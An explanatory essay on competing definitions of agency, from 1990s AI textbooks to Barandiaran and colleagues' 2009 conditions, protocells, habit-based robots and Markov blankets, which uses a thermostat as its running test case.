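# Four properties proposed as defining an agent: boundary, goals, source of action and adaptivity

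## The four properties, and the definitions of an agent that came before them

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one to which things merely happen, and agency is the capacity that makes a system an agent. Philosophers, biologists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all use the word "agent", and they rarely disagree about whether it applies to a person or a stone. It is harder to decide whether a household thermostat is an agent. The thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches a heater on when the room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, which keeps the room near the temperature someone has set.

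In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) trace the question of what counts as an agent to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked what principle could settle it for a rock, a thermostat and a robot. Nearly all of these researchers work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial which actions earn it the most reward. They start from four properties, all of which a system must have to count as an agent. They built the list on an earlier one in *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which has three conditions and does not separate adaptivity from goals.

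1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. With the thermostat, someone has to say where it ends: at the plastic case on the wall, or further out, so as to take in the wiring and the heater.
2. The system is the source of its own action. When the heater comes on, did the thermostat turn it on, or did the cold air do so by bending a strip of metal inside the case?
3. The system has goals, or norms, that regulate its dealings with the environment. A warm room looks like a goal, but it may belong to the person who set the dial.
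4. The system adapts its behaviour in light of those goals. The thermostat's output does follow its readings. Whether following one fixed rule for ever amounts to adapting is another matter.

### Policies, rewards and two kinds of condition

In this literature, a system is any part of the world that someone has singled out for study, and its environment is whatever else in the world interacts with it. Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs. For example, a thermostat's inputs are temperature readings and its outputs are the commands "on" and "off".

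A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides, calls this rule the agent function and writes it as

$$f: P^* \to A$$

where $P^*$ is the set of possible observation histories and $A$ is the set of actions. The histories matter even for a thermostat. Suppose that it turns the heater on below 19°C, turns it off above 21°C, and in between leaves the heater as it was. A reading of 20°C then settles nothing by itself. If the previous reading was 18°C, the heater is on and stays on; if it was 22°C, the heater is off and stays off.

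Researchers use a reward function, which assigns a numerical score to situations or actions, to represent a goal. A reward function for this thermostat could give 1 point for every minute the room is between 19°C and 21°C, and 0 for every other minute. An observer could reconstruct the thermostat's policy fairly well from a log of its readings and when it switched on or off, but would have to supply the reward function themselves. Writing one down does not show that the thermostat has a goal.

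A condition is necessary for agency if nothing can be an agent without it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is an agent. Electricity, for example, is necessary for an electric heater to warm a room, but it is not sufficient, since the heating element may have burnt out. Barandiaran and colleagues claim that each of their three conditions is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. Someone could dispute such a list by finding an agent that lacks one of the properties, or something that has them all and still is not an agent. Abel and colleagues also treat agency as all or nothing, though they leave room for an account with degrees.

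### The definitions of 1994 to 2000

Most of the earlier definitions date from the 1990s, when the word "agent" marked a break with the established style of artificial intelligence. Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, contrasts agents with traditional systems, in which a human operator noticed a problem, described it to the program in symbols, received a symbolic answer and carried it out. An agent has its own sensors and actuators, works in surroundings that change while it computes, and has to find out for itself which problem comes next. Roboticists, programmers and theoretical biologists all took up the word. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, suspected that each definition, including their own, grew out of the examples its author had in mind.

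The least demanding of the well-known definitions is also the most widely taught. It comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), which about 200 colleges and universities were using in the year it was published. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts with which it changes things. This definition doesn't require an agent to have goals. Russell and Norvig consider success only when they define a rational agent, which does the right thing as judged by a "performance measure", the criteria for how well an agent has done. Something can therefore be an agent even if it performs badly or has no criteria to meet. A thermostat easily meets the definition, and Roli lists it next to humans and robots.

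Smithers (1995), quoted by Barandiaran and colleagues, emphasized interaction. His agents can initiate an interaction with their environment and sustain it continuously, as an essential part of their normal functioning. The word "initiate" is an attempt to capture the source of action, one of the four properties, and it is stronger than anything in the textbook definition. It is also hard to apply. The thermostat switches the heater on, but only after the room has cooled, so it is unclear whether the thermostat initiates the interaction. Goals are again not mentioned, though "normal functioning" may imply a standard, since a system that can function normally can presumably also malfunction.

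Maes makes goals central to her definition. An agent is a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, dynamic environment. A goal can be a state to reach, a reward to maximise, or an internal need to keep within a "viability zone". A thermostat does something close to the last of these, although the temperature it regulates is the room's and not its own. It might still not qualify as an agent, because a single changing temperature is hardly a complex environment, but Maes doesn't specify how complex or dynamic the environment must be.

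She then adds two further grades. An agent is autonomous if it decides for itself how to relate sensor data to motor commands so that it attends to its goals successfully, and adaptive if it gets better at achieving them with experience. "Adaptive" in her sense means learning, which an ordinary thermostat never does. In their 2025 list, Abel and colleagues use "adaptivity" differently, to mean that outputs depend on inputs in pursuit of a goal, which is mostly covered by her definition of "autonomous".

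In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) also required goals, but allowed them to be internal or external, so a temperature set by the householder counts. In the wording that Barandiaran and colleagues quote, the agent must have a body, pursue its goals "by its own actions" and remain in continuous long-term interaction with its environment. Requiring a body excludes pure software. Beer models agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems, meaning that both change over time and each influences how the other changes. For example, the heater comes on when the room cools and goes off when the room has warmed. The agent fits its environment well when the joint path of the two systems satisfies some constraint, such as the temperature staying between 19°C and 21°C. The model is clear and can be studied mathematically, but it raises a problem for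 the phrase "by its own actions". If agent and environment are jointly responsible for the behaviour, as Beer holds they generally are, it is unclear what makes the actions the agent's own.

Franklin and Graesser reviewed about ten definitions of an agent and asked whether several of them excluded a payroll program, the sort of software nobody wants to call an agent. Under their own definition, which has more parts than most, an autonomous agent is situated in an environment and is part of it, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later through its present actions. The payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request also fails, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur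 might pass.

A thermostat also meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, as they acknowledge: "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, describes its environment as one variable, the temperature, and its agenda as a single drive, built in by its maker, to keep the temperature within a range. Having its "own agenda" is evidently a modest requirement, since Franklin and Graesser accept goals that another agent designed in.

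They also require every agent to respond in good time to changes in its environment, control its own actions, have goals, and run continuously, but they treat learning as optional. The first three requirements match a weak form of adaptivity, the source of action, and goals in the 2025 list, so the 1996 list is closer to it than any other from that decade. The fourth requirement is continuity over time, whereas the 2025 list has a boundary instead. Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, then at Apple, had included a similar requirement in their 1994 definition for KidSim. They defined an agent as a "persistent" software entity with a specific purpose, and said that persistence distinguishes it from a subroutine.

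Kauffman's definition of 2000 is the shortest. Barandiaran and colleagues quote him as defining an agent as a system that "can act on its own behalf in an environment". The word "behalf" adds the requirement that the system benefit from what it does. A bacterium benefits from reaching the food it swims towards, but a thermostat gains nothing from keeping a room warm. On the natural reading, Kauffman's definition therefore excludes the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser's includes, although the two definitions differ in little more than his use of "behalf" and their use of "agenda".

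| Definition | Boundary | Source of action | Goals | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | assumed | "acting", unexplained | absent | sensing, with no stated link to action |
| Smithers | assumed | "initiate" | at most implied | absent |
| Maes | assumed | only in "autonomous" agents | required, in several forms | in "autonomous" agents; learning is a further grade |
| Beer | assumed, with a body | "its own actions" | required, internal or external | treated separately, as fit |
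| Franklin and Graesser | assumed | control over its own actions | "own agenda" | timely response required; learning optional |
| Kauffman | assumed | "act" | "own behalf" | absent |

The first column is perhaps the most informative because all six definitions mention an environment, but none explains how to find the boundary between it and the system.

### The complaint about undefined words

Barandiaran and colleagues object that most of these definitions rely on intuitive notions of sensing, perception, action and goal without defining them. This matters because people who agree on how the words apply to humans and stones disagree about a Khepera (a small wheeled laboratory robot) roaming an arena, a protocell (a minimal chemical model of a living cell) pumping ions through its membrane, a bird gliding on the wind, or the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease. "Action" is the most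 problematic of these terms, because using it to define "agent" assumes much of what the definition was supposed to explain.

Russell and Norvig's definition does not specify what counts as perceiving. Suppose that a Khepera robot's motors run at constant speed and its sensors register nearby walls, but nothing connects the sensors to the motors. The robot perceives the walls if perceiving means only that a sensor changes state when a wall comes near, but not if that change must also affect what the robot does next. Both are reasonable uses of the word, so anyone applying the definition must first choose between them, and that choice settles whether the robot is an agent. The phrase "can be viewed as" adds to the problem, because a willing observer can view almost anything in almost any way.

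Franklin and Graesser had found the same weakness thirteen years earlier. If receiving input is sensing, producing output is acting, and the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then every program is an agent. To fix this, they required that a system's actions affect its later sensing. This partly works, because one can check for that kind of feedback without a theory of action. The payroll program fails the check, so the 2009 complaint is slightly unfair to them in this respect.

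Franklin's account of action, written a year later, is circular. He says that an action changes the state of an environment, but that some changes, such as a planet's motion, don't come from actions. Hammers and cars don't act either, because they are the instruments of the carpenter and the driver, who do. Yet he says that a thermostat acts to maintain a temperature range. His stated principle is that only autonomous agents produce actions, but he defines an autonomous agent as something that acts on its environment in pursuit of its own agenda. The principle therefore doesn't explain why the thermostat isn't the householder's instrument, as the hammer is the carpenter's. Franklin could reply that the thermostat has a built-in drive and the hammer has none. But he also says that to state such a drive is just to describe a straightforward causal mechanism, and many mechanisms have internal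 causes without anyone thinking they have an agenda.

Barandiaran and colleagues think that, ideally, a definition of an agent could be applied almost automatically to a physical system, or to a simulation whose variables give no indication of what they represent, to determine where the system ends, which norms it must satisfy and whether it is operating as an agent. They concede that their own definition is not yet complete.

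### Why an engineer can do without the answer

An engineer may find all this irrelevant. Russell and Norvig, in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote, offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and explicitly decline to divide the world into agents and everything else. The undefined words do no harm for that purpose, because an engineer who built a thermostat knows which part is the sensor and can look up the goal in the specification.

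Roli illustrates the tool with a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares, A and B. It observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. Its policy is a table with entries such as "on A and clean, go right" and "on A and dirty, suck", and similar entries for B. An engineer can compare this table with a rival one, or ask what happens if the dirt sensor fails, without deciding whether the machine really perceives dirt. The same headings (observations, actions, a measure of success) can describe a thermostat or a much more elaborate robot, which is a good reason for the definition to require little.

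The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* takes this attitude almost as far as possible. Its section *Agents* counts anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including the wind, gravity and a lamp. Its more useful distinction is between purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, and the rest, which it calls nature. Even this distinction is a modelling assumption, since it is appropriate to model a dog as purposive for some applications, while a non-purposive model is enough for others. A thermostat has embedded preferences, such as keeping the people in the room comfortable, and these are often the designer's own. The only reason to design an agent is to give it preferences, so the designer already knows whether it has them, which is the question a stricter definition would raise.

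In a more general defence, Franklin and Graesser argue that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, so a definition of something in the real world will always fail in some borderline cases. They add that a class too broad to be useful can be narrowed by adding properties, as in "learning agents" or "mobile learning agents". Barandiaran and colleagues themselves credit the loose concept with helping researchers to see cognition as situated in an environment, and to look for intelligence in the mechanisms that generate behaviour rather than in abstract symbolic algorithms, as an earlier generation had.

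The defence holds as long as somebody has written a specification. A chemist who has made a protocell that pumps ions has no document that names its sensors or states its goal. Calling the membrane an effector and a steady concentration of ions the goal already takes a side on whether the protocell is an agent. A definition that leaves those choices to its user therefore can't help the chemist decide that question, only record the decision.

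## The 2009 definition: three conditions and the organisation that meets them

Barandiaran and colleagues start by describing an agent as a system that does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. They expect nobody to dispute this description, which keeps only what the loose definitions of the 1990s have in common. It separates the questions that a definition has to answer, but it isn't yet a definition, because "does something" is as unclear as "acts".

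If a system does something, it has to be distinguishable from its environment. The 2009 paper calls this condition individuality, and it corresponds to the boundary in the 2025 list. If the system does it by itself, it has to be a source of activity, unlike a stone rolling downhill, which only undergoes the effects of gravity. This second condition is called interactional asymmetry because, although a system and its environment always influence each other, an agent changes how the two interact in a way that the environment typically doesn't. The third condition, normativity, is that what the system does can succeed or fail, which follows from its having a goal or norm. The paper uses "goal" and "norm" interchangeably, since in the simplest agents both are a condition that some process has to meet.

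The system has to meet these conditions without an observer's help, which makes them stricter than they sound. It has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, because if an observer draws the boundary, that observer is another agent to be explained. The norm also has to be the system's own and not its designer's. A household thermostat does badly on both counts, since people decide where it ends and what temperature it keeps.

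### Five cases

The paper applies the three conditions to five interactions between a system and its environment.

| Interaction | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the cell benefits | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
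| Bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A gas in a container meets none of the three conditions. Only the container holds the gas together, so it is not an individual, and there is nothing that could be the source of an action or have a norm.

In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane because the concentrations on the two sides differ. The cell is an individual, since it produces and repairs itself, including its membrane. The flow may also benefit the cell, for example by balancing its sugar concentration. But the cell's organisation plays no part in causing the flow, so osmosis fails the asymmetry condition.

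A Parkinson's tremor does not meet the normativity condition. The person's body starts the movement and supplies its energy, but the movement isn't subject to any norm that the person's organisation generates.

The kitten has a norm of keeping its temperature within the range it can survive, and being moved closer to its mother satisfies that norm. But the mother does the moving, so the kitten does not meet the asymmetry condition. Neither does a patient whose life a surgeon saves.

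The bacterium meets all three conditions. It swims towards higher concentrations of food by changing how its flagella rotate. Its metabolism regulates the swimming, which in turn keeps the metabolism supplied. Biologists call such movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis.

The "no" in the last column applies to the interaction, not the creature. A person with Parkinson's disease is an agent when pouring a cup of tea, and the cell may well be an agent when it pumps ions across its membrane against the direction they would drift.

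Barandiaran and colleagues claim that no two of the conditions are enough without the third, and the cases support this for two of the three pairs. The tremor has individuality and asymmetry but isn't an action. The kitten has individuality and normativity, but it isn't acting either. For the remaining pair, they have no example of something that has a norm and is the source of its activity but isn't an individual. They think there couldn't be one, because both properties have to belong to some individual. That is plausible, but it has the odd consequence that those two conditions are already enough to identify an agent. The individuality condition specifies what the other two apply to, but it doesn't rule out any further cases.

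They argue more briefly that the three conditions are together sufficient, on the grounds that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets all three and isn't an agent. One could ask for a stronger argument, since only one of their five cases meets all three conditions.

Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends heavily on which system one starts with. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) reports Fred Cummins's objection that if we treat the mother and kitten as a single feline family, the source of the movement lies inside the system, all three conditions seem to hold, and the family is an agent. Tomczyk concludes that observers with different research aims can pick out different systems, and so different agents, but she doesn't think this refutes the 2009 verdict. Barandiaran and his co-authors wanted a firmer basis for identifying agents, which they try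 to provide in the second half of their paper.

### An organisation that produces the three properties

A list of conditions can separate agents from non-agents, but it doesn't explain what kind of thing could have the listed properties. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore add what they call a generative definition, which describes an organisation from which the three properties follow. This means looking inside the system, which they consider much better evidence of agency than behaviour alone. In their definition, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if it meets the following clauses, reworded and renumbered here.

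1. S is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if isolated from the network.
2. The processes outside S that can affect S, and that S affects, make up its environment E.
3. S depends on certain conditions, which S itself specifies and which depend in turn on E.
4. S modulates the coupling C adaptively. To modulate the coupling is to alter the constraints that determine it, and the alteration is adaptive if it helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

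A system that meets the first three clauses has an autonomous organisation. The biologist Francisco Varela used "autonomous" in this sense in 1979. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "law".

Barandiaran has since published a worked example. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, restates the three conditions almost unchanged, except that he renames the second "causal asymmetry", and applies them to a protocell whose chemistry consists of three reactions:

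$$A \to B + W, \qquad B \to C + M, \qquad C + F \to 2A$$

F is food that enters from outside, and W is waste that leaves. Molecules of M assemble into a membrane around the reactions. Each turn of the cycle uses one A and one F and produces two As, one W and one M, so the network makes more of itself as long as food arrives.

The protocell meets the first clause because each reaction uses something that another reaction makes. If the third reaction stops, A runs out and so does everything else. The membrane is also part of the network, because it holds the reactants together and decays unless the second reaction replaces the molecules it loses.

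The protocell meets the second clause because it takes in and changes the surrounding chemicals, which make up its environment. The clause is worded a little too narrowly, since it excludes anything that affects the system but that the system can't affect. Read strictly, it would exclude the sun from a plant's environment. The protocell meets the third clause because it needs F, and its own chemistry determines that F is food and some other molecule is not.

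The fourth clause concerns the membrane. If food comes in too fast, the protocell bursts, and if it comes in too slowly, the cycle runs down. A membrane that changes how much it lets through in response to what is happening inside modulates the coupling in a way that keeps the protocell going. Barandiaran offers this as a minimal case of action, though he admits that people recognise agency more readily in something that swims.

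The three properties follow fairly directly:

- **Individuality** comes from the first clause. An investigator can find out which processes belong to the system by checking which ones depend on one another, and doesn't have to decide the matter by convention.
- **Normativity** comes from the first and third clauses. Some changes, inside or outside, would make the network fall apart, so there are things that must happen if it is to continue.
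- **Interactional asymmetry** comes from the fourth clause, because the system's own organisation determines how the coupling changes.

Barandiaran and colleagues derive normativity from what this literature calls precariousness. The parts of a living system stop working when the rest of the system no longer supports them, so the system lasts only as long as it keeps doing what is needed. A cell, unlike a rock, can't last without doing anything, and Barandiaran and colleagues take this to be why there is something that a cell ought to do, whatever it is in fact doing. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that for a metabolism "to be" is an intrinsic goal. The fact that a thing will otherwise fall apart provides a standard of success and failure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is enough for the definition even if one doubts that an "ought" follows.

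The first clause should also answer Cummins, but as worded it doesn't. If we count all the processes in the mother and the kitten together, each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so the family meets the condition. The paper also calls the processes "interdependent", which suggests the stronger requirement that every part of the network depends, directly or through intermediate steps, on every other part. The family mostly fails that requirement, since the kitten can't live without its mother but she can live without the kitten. However, her milk dries up if nothing suckles, so at least one process in her body depends on the kitten, and the definition doesn't specify how much mutual dependence makes two animals one individual.

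### What self-organisation lacks, and why agency takes time

Many things that nobody regards as agents also sustain themselves to some extent. Heating a thin layer of liquid from below makes it circulate in regular cells, known as Bénard cells. The pattern forms without anyone arranging it, and it helps to keep itself going by channelling the movement of the molecules. Barandiaran grants such patterns "a rudimentary form of a recursive self" and accepts that a tornado can change its surroundings. But a tornado can do nothing to survive a change in the weather, and Bénard cells vanish when the heating stops. Neither meets the fourth clause, which requires control over the conditions a system depends on.

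He also thinks that they lack organisation in the proper sense. In a Bénard cell all the molecules contribute in the same way, whereas A, B, C and M each do something different for the protocell. Chemistry makes these different roles possible, because a molecule's shape determines which reactions it can take part in, and a newly formed molecule will accumulate if it speeds up the reactions that produce it. He describes the transition as continuous, with intermediate cases such as the spots that form in some chemical mixtures. If so, an "if and only if" definition imposes a sharp boundary on a gradual change.

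Barandiaran and colleagues add that nobody could recognise an agent from a snapshot. The dependence of one process on another shows up only over time, and a system can compensate for a disturbance only if some time passes before the disturbance does damage. They quote Di Paolo's earlier account of an action as an event with phases, in which the system senses that things are getting worse, a corrective mechanism starts, the trend reverses, and the mechanism switches off. Space matters less, since a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient registers only that the concentration rises or falls as it swims, not that it is moving from one place to another.

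They leave a harder problem open. In a footnote, they require regulation to come from the system as a whole. A subsystem that regulates by a fixed rule, whatever state the rest of the system is in, counts as an external constraint, even if it sits inside the membrane. That would explain why the bacterium in their table performs chemotaxis that depends on its metabolism. They ask what status a reflex has but don't answer, though much useful behaviour in living things comes from reflexes and other mechanisms that run more or less independently of the rest. They also say they can't yet explain how a system responds to norms that arise from the way all its parts depend on each other.

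### Agents that are not alive

Living things meet the 2009 definition whenever they have to regulate their interactions with the environment to survive, which is the basis for the paper's claim that life is sufficient for agency. This condition matters because a cell undergoing passive osmosis is alive but isn't acting.

The 2009 definition doesn't require an agent to be alive. Besides chemical reactions, the processes could be tissues, large-scale patterns of brain activity, social habits, or sensorimotor loops, in which what an animal senses guides its movement and its movement changes what it senses next. Several networks of this kind can exist in the same body. The threat to the system can be something less than death, such as a tension or imbalance that draws the whole system into correcting it, so more serious threats never arise.

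Habits are the most promising candidate. A habit persists because someone keeps exercising it, and fades when they stop. A smoking habit can persist while it damages the smoker's body, so its conditions for survival differ from those of the body. The chapter *Sensorimotor agency* develops this idea. Animals with rich sensorimotor lives do many things that have little to do with survival, so biological well-being can't be the only source of their norms. The chapter proposes that a network of precarious sensorimotor patterns, each helping to stabilise the others, can meet the conditions for agency, and that an agent's acts are themselves the processes that make it an individual. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give a related account of purposive behaviour as managing tensions among many goals.

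A later study from Auckland applied the 2009 definition to a simple simulated robot. The robot's sensors and motors were connected to an "iterant deformable sensorimotor medium", which is roughly a controller that the robot's own activity reshapes, so that the robot tends to repeat what it has done before. Patterns of behaviour that recur often enough can sustain themselves, much as habits do. The study examined whether these patterns, rather than the robot's body, could qualify as agents.

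The answer was a qualified yes. Certain structures in the simulation counted as autonomous individuals, and they could adapt to environmental changes in ways that improved their chances of persisting. To find out what kind of adaptation this was, the study compared it with two forms of bacterial chemotaxis, one in which the bacterium's metabolism influences its swimming and one in which it doesn't. The comparison is sensible given the footnote about fixed rules, because a pattern that happens to react helpfully has a weaker claim to agency than one whose own condition guides the reaction.

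The study is good evidence that one can apply the definition outside biology. It is weaker evidence that the definition is correct, because it assumes the 2009 conditions and tests what meets them. Someone also had to argue that each pattern was an individual, whereas the ideal definition would apply almost automatically.

### Norms and agents larger than one body

The definition works best for bacteria. McGann, in *Situated Agency*, argues that it fits human action less well, because our norms are rarely ours alone. By the definition itself, an agent acts by modulating its coupling with the environment, so he argues that agency arises between the two rather than inside the agent. Norms don't have to be internal to the agent either. For example, how well a tailor cuts cloth depends on the fabric, the tools, the customs of her trade, current fashion and where fashion is likely to go in the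 coming months, not all of which can be found in her own organisation.

McGann supports this with the work of the psychologist Roger Barker, who set up a field station in a small American town in the 1940s to record how people behave in ordinary life. Only about half of the behaviour Barker's team saw was a response to something another person had just done, though they had expected most of it to be. They could predict some aspects of children's behaviour better from where the children were (a drugstore, an arithmetic class, a basketball game) than from what each child was like. Barker called such a place, together with its routines, a behaviour setting.

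The findings show that settings shape what people do, but not that the norms belong to the setting rather than to the people in it. A child who has learned how to behave in an arithmetic class would produce the same data. Barandiaran and colleagues had anticipated the point. They accept that a norm can originate in society, but reply that an individual still has to internalise it, act on it, and succeed or fail. McGann doesn't deny that there are individual agents, and says that every such situation must contain some, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. He has a strong case that not all of a person's norms come from self-maintenance, although the generative definition, read strictly, seems to require that they do.

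He also notes that behaviour settings tend to organise the people in them to keep the setting going. In a committee meeting, for example, a member who speaks out of turn gets corrected. This sounds rather like the first clause of the definition, which raises the question of whether the committee could itself be an agent.

Tomczyk thinks that some groups can be. The norms that hold a group together come from interactions between its members, nobody imposes them from outside, and the group enforces them. She considers John Mingers's objection that a group doesn't produce its own components, since people come from biological reproduction, can leave when they like, and can belong to several groups at once. One reply, which she takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, is that a group's components are communications, not people, and that communications give rise to further communications. Mingers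 answers that Luhmann never explains how communications arise from the people communicating, and Tomczyk concedes that problems about production and boundaries remain.

She extends the argument to a person using a device such as a smartphone. If each continually affects what the other does next, they form one system, and she sees no serious objection to calling that system an agent. But this doesn't fit the definition's clauses, because the processes that keep the person alive don't depend on the phone, and the phone doesn't fall apart when its owner puts it down. She acknowledges that only the human part sets the system's boundary, and that the human is also responsible for its meeting the other two conditions, but argues that it doesn't matter where in the system this happens. It's hard to see what the phone then adds, beyond letting the person do more. Her case for groups is stronger,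 because a group's norms would disappear if its members stopped interacting.

### Robots and software

Most people who build robots and programs call them agents, but hardly any of these systems maintain themselves in the sense the definition requires. This could be a sign that the definition is too narrow, since it would be strange if a robot that navigates a building and delivers parcels were less of an agent than a protocell that adjusts its membrane.

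Barandiaran and colleagues accept most of this consequence. In their view, people usually call a robot an agent only because its parts are bolted together into something that moves as a unit and because it does well by criteria that an observer finds useful. They conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as optimising an externally fixed function. This rules out much software, including any program whose only norm is to maximise a reward function that somebody else wrote. They allow, however, that a model can explore one aspect of agency without meeting all three conditions, and they offer their definition as one of "minimal agency", which they don't expect to fit every legitimate use of the word.

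In his later paper, Barandiaran gives another reason for not taking robots as a starting point for explaining agency, which is that they need humans to design them and keep them in existence. He promises to return to the subject at the end of the paper but doesn't. Dependence on humans is a fair reason not to start with robots, but it would be a poor reason to deny that they could ever be agents. A newborn kitten also depends on another agent to survive, and the 2009 paper counts it as an individual with norms of its own.

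A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock when its battery runs low is a harder case for the definition. Driving depends on charge, and charge depends on driving to the dock, so either process would run down without the other. The robot needs a working dock, which is a condition in its environment, and it changes course in a way that keeps both processes going. It nearly qualifies under a literal reading of the clauses, but the footnote about regulation by fixed rules excludes it. An engineer chose the battery level at which the robot turns back, and that rule stays the same whatever else happens to the machine. The wiring and the program also survive a flat battery, whereas a starved bacterium doesn't start again when food arrives. So the exclusion of robots depends less on the idea of self-maintenance than on how much of the system must be lost when the processes stop and on where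 the rule came from, and the clauses don't specify either.

The 2009 paper allows that machines could qualify as agents through habits. A robot whose behaviour had to sustain itself, and adjusted to threats to its own coherence, would have norms that no designer had written down, even if its metal body were in no danger. The paper describes this as robotics' best opportunity to address agency in the strong sense, and the Auckland robot is a small step towards it. An engineer might not want such a robot, because it would act to preserve its habits, which might have nothing to do with its intended task, such as delivering parcels.

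## Boundary: what separates an agent from its environment

Barandiaran and colleagues don't accept a boundary that only an observer has drawn, partly because an observer can group almost anything into a system. For example, a table, a pen, paper, a computer and a lamp form a workplace only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. Mechanical links hold a clock together and gravity holds the planets in their orbits, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the clock, for instance by asking what helps it tell the time. Hans Jonas had argued in 1968 that people grant an artefact its identity, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

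Their other reason is an infinite regress. If an agent has a boundary only because an observer drew one, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs a boundary drawn by another observer, and so on.

The regress stops if there is one agent whose boundary nobody else drew, so the argument doesn't show that every agent has to draw its own. If a biologist has a boundary of her own, she can draw boundaries around a thermostat and a robot, and the explanation of those boundaries ends with her.

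The argument is stronger if it is about the definition of "agent" rather than particular agents. A definition that mentions an observer is circular if an observer is a kind of agent, and so can't help decide whether anything is an agent. But avoiding the circle doesn't require every agent to draw its own boundary. A coastline separates an island from the sea, though neither a surveyor nor the island put it there. An agent's boundary might likewise be a fact about how the world is arranged, which an observer, or a computer program that isn't an agent, could discover. A cell does build its own membrane, so Jonas's description suits it well. For agents in general, the regress doesn't rule out boundaries that exist without anyone drawing them, and much of the formal work treats boundaries this way.

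### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates two other sets. Once an observer knows the values in the blanket, learning about one side gives no further information about the other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term.

Take a thermostat with a poor sensor and an unreliable switch. The room is cold half the time, the sensor reads it correctly 90% of the time, and the switch follows the sensor 90% of the time. If an observer learns only that the room is cold, the probability that the switch is on is

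$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

while in a warm room it is 0.18. So the room carries information about the switch. But if the observer already knows that the sensor reads "cold", the probability is 0.9 whatever the room is really like. The sensor reading is a Markov blanket between the room and the switch.

In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed blankets as the boundaries of living things. He divides the world into external states, internal states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states affect directly, and active states, which internal states affect directly. In a thermostat, the sensor reading is a sensory state and the command to the heater is an active one. Friston's free energy principle starts from this division. The principle holds, roughly, that if a system has a blanket and stable long-run statistics, its internal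 states will appear to infer what lies outside from what reaches the blanket.

An obvious objection is that things nobody calls agents have blankets too. A stone lying in the open, for example, can be divided into a surface layer, a second layer beneath it, and a core. Heat can pass between the air and the core only through the two layers, so together they separate the core from the air. The surface layer counts as sensory, because the air affects it directly and the core doesn't. The second layer counts as active, because the core affects it directly and the air doesn't.

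A defender of the free energy principle can accept that a stone has a blanket. They can reply that a blanket separates a thing from its surroundings, and that whether the thing is an agent depends on something further, such as what its active states do. Though limited, this reply seems right, because a boundary is only one of the four properties and does not have to exclude stones on its own.

However, the stone also has too many blankets. If we divide it into ten layers around a core, any two neighbouring layers separate what is inside them from what is outside. The stone's real surface is one of nine candidates, and the definition gives no reason to prefer it. An animal likewise has a blanket at its skin and others round its organs and cells. Anyone who wants a single boundary has to choose one, so the boundary again depends on an observer.

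The definition of a blanket is also less settled than it looks. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that different papers define it differently. Friston's 2013 version is about direct influence: external and internal states may not affect each other except through the blanket. Later versions are about long-run statistics. With $\psi$ for external states, $\lambda$ for internal ones, and $s$ and $a$ for the sensory and active states, they require that

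$$p^*(\psi, \lambda \mid s, a) = p^*(\psi \mid s, a)\; p^*(\lambda \mid s, a)$$

where $p^*$ is the probability of finding the system in a given state in the long run. At least one of the later works claims that the condition on influence implies the condition on statistics. Biehl and colleagues prove with counterexamples that neither implies the other.

A system can meet the condition on influence but fail the condition on statistics. Suppose a thermostat stores the average of its last ten readings. The room affects this average only through the sensor, so the condition on influence holds. But each reading is noisy and the room changes temperature slowly, so the average estimates the room's temperature better than the latest reading does. An observer who knows the latest reading can still learn about the room from the stored average, so the condition on statistics fails.

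For the opposite case, take one external and one internal variable that change as follows, with independent random noise of equal strength in each:

$$\dot{\psi} = -\psi - r\lambda + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot{\lambda} = -\lambda + r\psi + \text{noise}$$

The inside and the outside push each other equally hard in opposite directions. In the long run these effects cancel, so the value of one variable gives no information about the value of the other at the same moment. They look statistically separate, even though each directly influences the other all the time for any nonzero $r$.

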